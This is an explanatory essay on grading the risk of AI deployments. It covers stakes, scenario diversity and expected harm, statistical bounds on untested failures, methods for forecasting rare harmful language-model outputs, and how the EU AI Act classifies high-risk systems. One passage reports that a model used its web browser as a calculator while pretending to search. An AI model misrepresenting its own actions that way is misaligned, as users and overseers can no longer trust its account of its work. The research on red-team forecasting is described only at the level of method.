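# Stakes and scenario diversity in grading the risk of AI deployments

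## What are stakes, scenario diversity and difficulty, and how do they differ?

Governments and AI companies sort AI systems into risk tiers, categories of deployment or model that each carry a fixed set of duties or safeguards. A low-tier system may need only a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine, while a high-tier system may need testing, documentation and human oversight before anyone can sell it. Because they can't examine every system closely, governments and companies usually decide how much scrutiny a system gets by asking how bad a failure would be.

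Suppose a regulator has time to examine only one of two deployments. The first does a single task on familiar kinds of input, but a mistake can injure someone. The second gets requests that its builders never thought of, but people can correct most of its mistakes. The regulator's choice depends on how much harm each deployment would do and how much of that harm an examination could find in advance. Both depend only partly on how severe the mistakes can be.

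### The terms

Stakes, also called severity, are how bad the harm is when a system fails in a given situation. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which also includes how likely the danger is to cause damage. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. Stakes belong with hazard because they describe the harm a failure would do, not how often failures happen.

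Scenario diversity is how many meaningfully different situations a deployed system meets, and how evenly its use is spread over them. The differences must be meaningful because a raw count of possible inputs would make almost every deployment look diverse. All but the most trivial programs have far more possible input combinations than anyone could test (Musa and Ackerman, *Quantifying Software Validation*, 1989). For example, no two photographs of a gas meter match pixel for pixel, but they all show one of a limited set of dials in better or worse light. A help desk where nearly every caller wants a password reset is also less diverse than one that gets the same kinds of requests in equal shares. Musa and Ackerman call a program's inputs and their relative frequencies its "operational profile", and scenario diversity describes the breadth and evenness of that profile.

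A narrow deployment involves few kinds of tasks and inputs, so its developers can list most of them in advance. In an open-ended deployment, users or surroundings can present situations that nobody listed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) similarly distinguishes "known unknowns" within a well-defined task from "unknown unknowns" across a broad range of related tasks. His examples of systems that must handle the latter are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

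Difficulty is how hard it is for a system to act correctly in a given situation. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, use an exact definition from software reliability research. They imagine drawing a program at random from all those that a development process might produce, and define the difficulty of an input as the probability that the program fails on it. They cite data on about 3,000 programs that different people wrote for the same fairly simple problem. About 10% of the programs failed on the easiest input and about 23% on the hardest, so difficulty can more than double from one situation to another even within one small task.

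Part of this variation comes from the situations themselves. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) restates a central idea of this research, that separate teams tend to find the same test cases easy or hard. But *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the idea to neural networks, notes that an input may be hard for one way of building a system and easy for another. A person's sense of what is hard therefore may not reliably predict what a machine will get wrong.

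Exposure, a term from car safety, is how often a system is in a situation where a given failure would be dangerous. For example, brake failure may kill someone on a highway but is harmless in a car parked on level ground. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) expresses exposure as a rate, such as once an hour, or as a share of driving time, such as 1%. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, treats exposure as part of the probability of harm, separate from severity.

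Exposure and scenario diversity both concern how often situations arise, but exposure is a figure for one situation or group of situations, while diversity is a property of the whole profile. A safety engineer can rate the exposure of every situation on a list without learning how many situations the list leaves out. Exposure is also hard to rate correctly. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (Czerny, Suchala and Runyon, 2014) argues that a mishap typically needs several conditions at once, whereas the tables in the car industry's safety standard treat conditions one at a time and can give a value that is too high or too low.

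### How they come apart

Chess is difficult, and few people play it well. Its scenario diversity is low because the rules are fixed and every position comes from the same game, and its stakes are low because losing injures nobody. An emergency stop switch has a very simple task, with one input and one correct response, but its stakes are high because someone's life may depend on it. ISO/IEC list emergency stop equipment among the protective measures that designers may have to add to a machine.

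A task can also involve varied situations without being difficult. Chollet mentions sorting algorithms with a proof of correctness. Such a program can receive any list of numbers, and the proof covers all of them in advance. So a regulator who knows that a deployment is dangerous cannot tell from that alone whether the task is hard or its situations are varied. Dangerous tasks may turn out to be hard more often than not, but someone would have to check that empirically.

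### Expected harm

A single sum shows where each of these properties acts. Number the situations that a system can meet, and let i stand for any one of them. The expected harm of one use is then

H = Σᵢ pᵢ × fᵢ × sᵢ

where pᵢ is how often situation i occurs, as a share of all uses, fᵢ is the rate at which the system fails in it, and sᵢ is the severity of that failure. The sign Σ is an instruction to work out the product for each situation and add the results. Multiplying H by the number of uses gives the total harm of the deployment, which is why a mild fault in a very popular product can do more damage than a grave one in a product that few people use.

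Engineers already use sums of this form. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate the safety risk of an automated car. For each traffic scenario, the exposure is multiplied by the probability of a crash and by its consequences, such as the severity of injuries. These products are then added up over the car's whole operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other stated conditions its makers designed it for. Bishop and Strigini use only the p and f parts. They weight the difficulty of each input by how often it comes up, and the total is a program's expected failure probability. Difficulty is similar to f, but it describes the situation for a whole family of possible systems, while f is the record of the one system in use.

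The variable s represents stakes. Scenario diversity has no separate variable, which makes it easy to overlook, but it affects the sum in several ways.

Scenario diversity affects H most directly through the spread of p. In a diverse deployment, use is spread across many situations, each with a small share. This matters because systems fail more often in some situations than in others. If a system failed equally often and equally badly everywhere, H would be the same whatever the profile. Bishop and Strigini note that one safety system can have different failure probabilities in two settings with different mixes of demands. In a narrow deployment, developers can focus on the few situations that make up most of the use, but in a diverse one they have no obvious place to focus.

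Diversity can also raise f, because a longer list of situations is likely to include more that the developers never trained or tested the system on.

It can also be hard to estimate p and f. Someone has to have encountered a situation to estimate how common it is, and to have tested the system in it, usually many times, to estimate the failure rate. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the number of scenarios that an automated car may meet in its lifetime as virtually infinite, and they count the improbable ones among the main challenges in collecting scenarios for tests. *H* is therefore harder to estimate for such a car, though it still has a true value.

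This problem is older than AI. Critics of a well-known American study of nuclear reactor accidents objected that any list of accident scenarios is finite while the possibilities are not, so no analysis could ever satisfy them. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete but rejected the critics' conclusion, because the list for every alternative to a reactor is incomplete too. They proposed adding a category called "other" for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability from the evidence, which always includes the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. In a narrow AI deployment, "other" may be small enough to ignore, but in an open-ended one it may include a good part of next year's use. Risk analysts still face this limit. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, a 2026 paper on autonomous ships, a risk description covers only the hazardous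 events that the analyst chose to include.

Kaplan and Garrick would also have objected to H as a definition of risk. They thought "probability times consequence" misleading because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to keep the full set of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and use it to plot the probability of damage at or above each level. The objection is sound. The sum helps keep track of the parts but doesn't settle how much to fear each outcome, so two deployments with the same H may deserve different treatment, and a regulator who gives extra weight to catastrophes is making a defensible choice about values.

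### Four examples

Crossing stakes with scenario diversity gives four kinds of deployment, with one example of each in the table.

| | Low or moderate stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Software that reads gas meters from photographs | Software that screens retinal photographs for eye disease |
| **Open-ended** | A consumer chatbot | A driverless city taxi |

The meter reader and the retinal screener differ most in s. Their tasks are much alike: the meter reader takes a photograph and returns a number, and the screener takes one kind of image and returns one of a few possible answers. If the meter reader misreads a digit, a household gets a wrong bill, and the next reading will probably expose the error. But if the screener misses a disease, the patient may lose sight that treatment would have saved.

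Users can ask a consumer chatbot about anything. Within an hour, it could receive questions about homework, a recipe, a letter to a landlord and chest pain. Most of its errors waste a little time or money, but some do far more harm. The two axes of the table are not fully independent here, because a system that accepts any request will sometimes receive a high-stakes one, even if its maker did not intend that use. "Moderate stakes" therefore describes most of the chatbot's failures, but the worst can be much more serious.

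Driverless taxis have both properties. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lets riders travel at any hour across its service areas, which were in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A service area excludes some roads from the profile, but it does not limit what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers may do on the rest. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had. A system can therefore have a low failure rate in an open-ended setting, but it took a great many miles to establish Waymo's rate, and a new product has no such record.

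### Two claims to test

In principle, risk tiers can take all this into account. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define them as categories based on expected harm, with the response to each level fixed in advance. They add that, for advanced AI, measurement has so far mostly meant capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. NTIA's *Calibrate accountability inputs to risk levels*, part of a report by a US government agency, describes tiering by the seriousness of the possible harm and tiering by how capable the model is. Neither seriousness nor capability measures how many situations a deployment will meet.

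Some official examples fit that pattern. *Risk levels*, a guide to the EU's AI Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications with few or no duties. AI for health and road traffic faces strict rules, which would cover the retinal screener and the taxi. But the guide also gives the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and mentions special requirements for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models that often power chatbots.

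Critics can draw two claims from this. The first, the proxy claim, is that people who write risk tiers use danger as a proxy for difficulty, treating severe failures as if they were also likely and hard to find. This would be false if they grade severity for its own sake or assess probability separately. Even if the claim is true, the proxy could do little harm, provided that dangerous tasks do tend to be the hard ones.

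The other, the neglect claim, is that open-ended settings with moderate stakes are under-examined as a result. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk classes assume a system behaves in much the same way across contexts, whereas companies constantly repurpose and recombine their systems, so a model with a low-risk label may produce high-risk outcomes inside a larger decision process. This gives the claim some support, but the argument only explains how classification can go wrong and doesn't estimate how much harm is missed. A lightly regulated tier doesn't prove neglect either, since a legislature may have deliberately chosen lighter rules for reversible harms. The neglect claim needs evidence that these deployments cause substantial harm, that closer examination would have caught a fair amount of it, and that the way the tiers are drawn is why that examination didn't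 happen.

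## Why does a wider range of situations make failures harder to rule out?

A system that passes every test may still fail in use. Testers can estimate how often it might fail, but the estimate depends on how many tests they ran and how closely those tests resemble later use. That resemblance is much harder to achieve in an open-ended deployment.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that a system fails in a share f of cases, and that the tests are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance that the system passes all n tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and their upper bound is the value of f for which

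(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the left side is close to e^(−nf). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication. They credited it to Hanley and gave it, for n above 30, as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

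After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then use the product 100 million times, it could fail 30,000 times, and that would still be consistent with the test results.

The bound 3/n does not depend on the number of situations. It would be as good for a chatbot as for a system that reads gas meters if testers could draw their cases at random from next year's use. Scenario diversity matters because they can't. Last year's photographs of gas meters are a fair sample of next year's, but a chatbot's users will make requests that nobody has collected yet. Passing more tests is no evidence about a kind of situation that the tests leave out.

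Even a perfect random sample bounds only the overall failure rate. If a system always fails in a situation that makes up one use in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of missing that situation. Missing it may not matter if the failure is a bad recipe, but it does if the user is describing a heart attack.

Testers who want a bound on the failure rate for each kind of situation have to divide their tests among them. With 10,000 tests and no failures, spread evenly over 10 kinds of situation, the bound for each is 0.3%. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only 10 tests, and the bound rises to about 26%. Drug regulators face the same problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists apply the 3/n rule to subgroups such as patients of one age or sex.

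That doesn't mean that the second system may fail in a quarter of all cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Averaging the thousand separate upper bounds would give 26%, although the system's pooled record supports a bound of 0.03%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions. A regulator who ranked systems by their upper bounds would rate the least tested one as the riskiest, even if none had ever failed. The paper recommends using all the available information and carrying the full uncertainty through the calculation.

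### Estimating what the tests missed

A log of past cases holds some information about the cases that are missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The quantity they wanted, which statisticians call the missing mass, is here the unseen share: the estimated fraction of future cases that belong to kinds not met in testing or past use. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give the Good–Turing estimate as

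U = N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log and n is the number of cases.

Kinds seen only once matter because, if we take one case out of the log and pretend that it arrives next, it would be new only if its kind had appeared exactly once. If we do this for every case in turn, the share that would have been new is N₁/n.

Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model names Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 3/15, or 20%. If the model had named Iraq again instead of Qatar, only Russia would appear once, and the estimate would drop to 7%. They call this sensitivity "fragility" and propose a correction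 that moves the estimate towards 50% when the sample is small.

Larger samples give steadier estimates. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the estimate at about 0.62/n for a sample of n cases, so with 10,000 cases the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points. It is usually much smaller when few kinds appear exactly once. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that nobody can guarantee the proportional error will shrink without assumptions about how the rare kinds are distributed.

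The estimate also applies only to the next case. A related formula, Good–Toulmin, predicts how many new kinds will appear in further cases, but Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it can become unstable once the new cases outnumber the old. A forecast from a log of 10,000 cases can therefore cover the next 10,000, but is unlikely to be reliable for the next million.

The unseen share also depends on what counts as a kind. It is 100% if every photograph of a meter is its own kind, and close to zero if all requests in English are a single kind. Two deployments' unseen shares are comparable only if both logs are sorted by the same rules.

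A system won't necessarily fail on an unfamiliar case either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link unfamiliar cases to failures for one type of task. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. Many other tasks do have patterns, and a system that has learned them may handle a new case as well as an old one. A model can also avoid the error by admitting it doesn't know.

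### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show how the parts fit together. Developers log 10,000 cases for each of two systems. In the narrow system's log, 50 kinds of case appear exactly once, so its unseen share is 0.5%. In the open-ended system's log, 2,000 kinds do, so its unseen share is 20%. Both systems fail in 0.1% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones. The overall failure rates are

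- narrow: 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 10% ≈ 0.15%
- open-ended: 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.08%

The open-ended system fails about 13.9 times as often as the narrow one. If its developers had tested it only on familiar kinds of case, they would have measured a failure rate of 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about 21. Testing the narrow system the same way would have given a rate that was too low by a factor of only 1.5.

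If each failure of the narrow system has a severity of 100 and each failure of the open-ended one has a severity of 5, the expected harm per use is 0.150 for the narrow system and 0.104 for the open-ended one. The narrow system has the higher expected harm per use when its failures are more than 13.9 times as severe as the open-ended system's, and here they are 20 times as severe.

The ranking can reverse when we compare total harm. If people use the narrow system 1 million times and the open-ended one 100 million times, the totals are about 150,000 and 10.4 million, so the open-ended system does about 70 times as much harm. A patient deciding whether to trust a scan would care about harm per use, but a regulator protecting a whole country has reason to look at the total.

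Most of the gap in failure rates comes from assuming that unfamiliar cases are a hundred times as likely to go wrong. That assumption is the only thing that changes in the table.

| Failure rate in unfamiliar cases | Narrow system overall | Open-ended system overall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.28% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.15% | 2.08% | 13.9 |
| 100% | 0.60% | 20.08% | 33.5 |

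The gap disappears in the top row, where both systems handle new cases as well as old ones. The ratio cannot exceed 40, the ratio of the two unseen shares.

The example also gives both systems the same failure rate in familiar cases, as if their tasks were equally difficult. If the narrow task were hard enough for its system to fail in 2% of familiar cases, that system's overall failure rate would be 2.04%, nearly equal to the other system's.

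Giving each system a single severity is also unrealistic, especially for an open-ended one. If one in a hundred of the open-ended system's failures has a severity of 1,000 and the rest stay at 5, its average severity rises to about 15, and it becomes twice as harmful per use as the narrow system. A few grave failures can outweigh many trivial ones, and a sample is most likely to miss the grave ones.

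Finally, the totals depend on the unseen share staying at 20% through 100 million uses. That share would fall if developers learned from each new kind of case, and it could rise if people found new uses for the product.

### Can developers fix rare failures one at a time?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has written two blog posts about rare cases, which statisticians call the long tail of a distribution. The first is about the value of automation. If a self-driving car needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred, someone still has to sit at the wheel on every trip. The car therefore provides very little of the value of one that needs no driver.

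Wentworth had run into the problem at a mortgage start-up. About 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, were fairly easy to automate. But most loans had something odd about them, such as alimony income or a half-finished roof repair, so a person had to read the file. For example, if each loan had 20 conditions, and each condition had an independent 10% chance of needing a person, only 12% of loans would go through without one.

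This argument holds where one person can't watch over many systems at once, either because there is no time to call for help or because the helper would need to know the whole case. It doesn't hold for a help desk, which can pass odd requests to a colleague and keep most of the savings from automating the rest. Where it does hold, companies earn the most by removing the person who would have caught the rare failures.

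The second post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020), argues that developers can't deal with such a tail by fixing problems as they appear. Wentworth imagines a fire insurer with $2.5 million in monthly revenue that faces claims of $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. It eventually eliminates 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite, because nearly all of that expected loss comes from enormous fires that haven't happened yet. The insurer has also eliminated smaller fires that might have served as warnings.

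The infinite loss is the weakest part of this argument, and it depends on how one reads the pattern of claims. If the insurer sees a claim of N million dollars or more once every N^1.5 months, which fits the figures for a year and a decade, the average loss is finite, at about $3 million a month. Readers of the post also objected that an insurer's liability has a limit. Wentworth agreed that most real losses are bounded, and rested the case instead on the possibility of a huge number of unrelated rare failures, each with a limited cost.

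The post illustrates this with a car that has 100 subsystems, any six of which may interact unexpectedly. Wentworth counts a trillion places where problems could arise. There are only about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, but that is still far too many to fix one by one. One reader replied that having many possible failures doesn't make failure likely. The reply is right about that, since a billion possible failures do little harm if their combined probability is tiny.

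How hard failures are to rule out therefore depends on how the failure rate is divided among different kinds of failure. Suppose a system fails in 2% of uses, and its developers immediately notice and permanently fix each new kind of failure. If 20 equally common kinds make up the 2%, almost no failures remain after 10,000 uses. If a million equally common kinds do, the failure rate is practically unchanged after 10,000 uses. After 100 million uses it would fall to about 0.27%, but the developers would have had to make about 865,000 separate repairs.

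Wentworth's argument fails when errors are similar, because one repair then removes many of them. Such repairs may be common in machine learning, where developers retrain a whole system instead of patching one case. A critic commenting on the post argued that an AI system that generalises well would also handle the long tail of rare situations well. Wentworth replied that a system can predict the world well without reliably doing what people want in odd cases. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fixing problems one at a time.

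The argument is also weak when errors do little harm. The same critic pointed out that the big technology companies write buggy software, fix it as complaints come in and make a lot of money. Wentworth accepted the example but replied that these companies would not have survived if one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. He then agreed with the critic's suggestion that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which varies by field and which ordinary testing can sometimes reach.

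People must also notice errors quickly to be able to repair them. A wrong meter reading turns up on a bill, but a chatbot user who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out. A quick response helps only if the harm happens more slowly. In August 2012, someone at the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a test program, which generated random orders, to the real stock market. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then the losses had ruined the firm.

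In open-ended deployments with moderate stakes, most errors do little harm, and heavy use reveals new kinds of failure sooner. But the argument that a wider range of situations makes failures harder to rule out still applies to errors that do substantial harm, go unreported or have little in common.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

Developers can estimate how likely a failure is before it occurs. Since 2025, several groups have tried to predict rare behaviour in language models from tests far smaller than the eventual use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes two differences between testing and use that these methods have to account for: users call a released model more often than testers did, and on more varied inputs. The methods handle the larger number of calls much better than the wider variety of inputs.

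A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query it refuses nearly every time can still produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measure the probability p that each query does so. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten queries with the highest scores. They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of one in n gives a forecast for the worst query among n. The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to predict events larger than any on record.

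The main tests used queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Low forecasts give false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

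These forecasts extrapolate from a few queries to many queries of the same sort. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from one distribution, and they state that they did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. Their method therefore accounts for the volume of use but not its variety.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model would need. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

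Their results also show how badly a single test can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless changes in wording also made a large difference. Another model had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They tried 25 rewordings of that question, and the one most likely to get a harmful answer had a 19% chance of doing so. This is a problem for anyone who sorts cases into kinds, because a model may respond very differently to two requests that a person would group together.

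Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst risk on queries they had held back, with good accuracy. But they had split a pool of rewordings at random, so nearly every held-back query was a paraphrase of one they had already measured. Entirely new requests would be a harder test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt makes a model consume excessive resources, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But its prompts are artificially generated, so its probabilities don't describe how often real users would trigger the behaviour.

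OpenAI has tackled variety more directly by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, replace the old model's last reply with one written by the new model, and use automated graders to count the bad replies. Past users have supplied the situations, so nobody has to list them in advance.

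OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations and forecast the rates of 20 categories of bad behaviour, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better in most of the categories whose rates changed substantially.

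Sample size still limits what this approach can find. With about 700,000 real conversations from after the release, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. The 3/n bound would be about 0.0004%, nearly seven times lower. Their threshold is higher because they assume auditors need to see a behaviour ten times to be sure of recognising it, and because they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. OpenAI acknowledges that a million-conversation test would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, though such a failure would still occur about ten times in 100 million.

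The evidence on changing use is fairly encouraging. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error from changes in what users asked would have been a factor of about 2.5. When they repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent data. The mix of requests to a chatbot may therefore be fairly stable from year to year, even though individual requests are new.

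That stability holds for ordinary chat with successive versions of one product. The ChatGPT data left out business customers, conversations with attached files and outside software that calls the model. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to sudden changes in what a model can do, such as a new tool that people use in ways the old conversations never included. The developer of a new product has no past conversations to replay, and has to use someone else's or guess how people will use the product.

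## What do AI laws grade?

Legislators have even fewer past cases to learn from than the developer of a new product, because they must set risk tiers for systems that nobody has built yet. The European Union's AI Act attempts this in detail. Article 3(2) defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to the formula for expected harm. But a company finds its system's tier mainly by checking whether the system's purpose is on a list, without estimating either quantity.

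*AI Act*, the European Commission's summary of the EU law, describes four tiers of risk. The top tier consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The third tier covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves everything else largely unregulated.

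### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 sets out a product route and a list route into the high-risk tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the product route covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws named in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It applies only if those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. These products include medical devices, so the retinal screener would normally take this route. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This definition is based on how bad a failure would be, regardless of how often it happens.

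The list route covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating people's credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. Under the draft, whether a system is on the list depends only on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Having a person check every output doesn't take a system off the list.

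Suppose one credit scorer handles a single type of loan in one town, and another handles every type of consumer loan in 27 countries. The second covers far more kinds of borrower, income and debt, but both are in the same tier. They would still be in the same tier if one made ten times as many mistakes as the other.

Probability matters before and after classification, but nobody has to measure how often a system fails in order to classify it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the list, cites a recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law) under which both severity and probability justify a place on the list. Once a system is in the high-risk tier, Article 9 requires the provider to estimate the system's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

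### What the exceptions reward

A system with a listed purpose can still escape the high-risk tier. Under Article 6(3), its provider may exempt it if its intended role is one of the following:

- to perform a "narrow procedural task"
- to improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's finished assessment unless someone properly reviews it
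- to prepare for an assessment.

The Act seems to exempt narrow procedural tasks because their scenario diversity is low. It gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and spotting duplicates. Each is a single, well-defined task, so a developer could probably list most of the ways it can go wrong.

But the European Commission's further examples show that the exception depends mainly on how little a system influences decisions. A system can qualify if it scans visa files, converts them to text and puts each document in a fixed folder, such as one for travel itineraries. Its inputs may be varied, since applicants from many countries send documents in many languages and layouts. If the system also labelled documents as more or less useful, it would no longer qualify. It would be reading the same documents, but its labels could sway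 the official who decides the case.

Conversely, a credit scorer may take a few standard inputs and return one number, but it is high-risk because that number can decide whether someone gets a loan. An assistant that finds legal provisions and internal guidance for an official deciding on benefits can fall outside the high-risk category because its task is preparatory, as long as it doesn't evaluate the case itself. The range of questions these cases raise doesn't affect the classification.

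Narrowness has some effect, because the Commission expects a procedural task to be clearly defined and limited in scope. An open-ended assistant probably wouldn't fit that description. Under the draft guidelines, companies also can't split a decision-making system into small modules and exempt each one, because modules that jointly shape a decision count as a single system. The same rule applies to AI agents that act in linked steps. This partly answers the objection in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies recombine low-risk systems into high-risk processes, but only where the combined process has a listed purpose.

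A system with little influence on a decision can still cause harm when it fails. If the visa system puts proof of income in the wrong folder, the official may never see it. The Commission accepts that some risk can remain in an exempt system. Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

A listed system can't qualify for an exception if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions might qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters. A customs system that rates shipments by their route and container number doesn't profile anyone. This rule depends on what a system does to people,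 regardless of how many kinds of case it handles.

### Three readings of "combination"

The EU AI Act doesn't explain how to combine probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares three readings.

*Expected risk* is calculated by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the results. H. Gasiola and colleagues object that an extreme harm with a tiny probability can then count as minimal risk.

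*Balancing analysis* starts from expected risk but also takes into account the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities.

*Severity-first grading* means judging severity first and weighing probability only for systems above a severity threshold. A regulator with limited resources might choose this because probability is harder to estimate. A regulator could also do the reverse and apply a threshold to probability before looking at severity.

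The order can change which systems get attention. In the invented example from the previous section, the narrow system fails in 0.15% of uses with a severity of 100, and the open-ended one fails in about 2% of uses with a severity of 5. Suppose a regulator sets thresholds of 50 for severity and 1% for failure rate. Only the narrow system goes on to the second step if the regulator grades severity first, and only the open-ended one does if it grades probability first. A regulator that started with severity would not find out that the open-ended system does far more harm in total, because nobody would have estimated its failure rate.

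Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. Their clearest evidence for the severity-first part is the bans. With some exceptions, the police may not use real-time biometric identification in public places, however small the chance of harm in a given case. The exceptions to the bans fit the balancing part. For example, employers may use AI to read workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. Annex III also fits the severity-first part, since it lists only uses that could have severe effects. According to Gasiola and colleagues, probability matters afterwards, when a provider shows under Article 6(3) that a listed system is unlikely to do harm.

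That last step conflicts with the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat the four exceptions as exhaustive and allow no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. On that reading, a credit scorer that almost never makes a mistake stays in the high-risk tier. Probability would then matter even less to classification than Gasiola and colleagues suggest. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

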